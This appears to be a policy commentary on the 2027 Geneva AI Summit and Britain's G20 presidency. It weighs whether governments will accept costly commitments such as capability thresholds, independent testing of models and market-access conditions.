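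Switzerland will host the next global AI summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, is leading the preparations (ICTjournal, *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027*, 2026). In inside-it.ch's *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen*, the Swiss member of parliament Gerhard Andrey writes that the summit must produce an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, along with standards and independent testing, because companies still largely check their own models.

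Other governments may have different priorities. *India & Switzerland Eye Stronger AI Ties*, in The Free Press Journal, reports that Indian and Swiss participants discussed data sharing, sustainable data centres and wider access to computing power at an official preparatory meeting in Bengaluru. These topics suggest that access could take priority over restraint, though one meeting between two countries is weak evidence about the final agenda.

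AI will also be central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to Chatham House, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham has promised to lead work on a global agreement. The G20 includes the United States, China and the four other large countries that did not sign the September call. But it works by consensus, so either developer country could weaken or block a text.

Another declaration in favour of safe AI would mean little, since governments and companies have already signed several. The 2027 meetings would be a real test if they asked governments to accept a specific cost. For example, governments could:

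- agree on a capability threshold and on what must happen when a model crosses it, such as a delay until independent evaluators have finished their work
- require companies to let those evaluators examine models that they use only internally
- introduce the same conditions for market access on the same date
- pay into the fund for poorer countries, with named donors and amounts

The main question at the G20 is whether the United States and China would accept any such commitment. In Geneva, other governments could also show whether they are willing to act without those two countries. They might agree to keep a model off their markets until it passes an independent test, even if its developer offers early access to any country that makes an exception.
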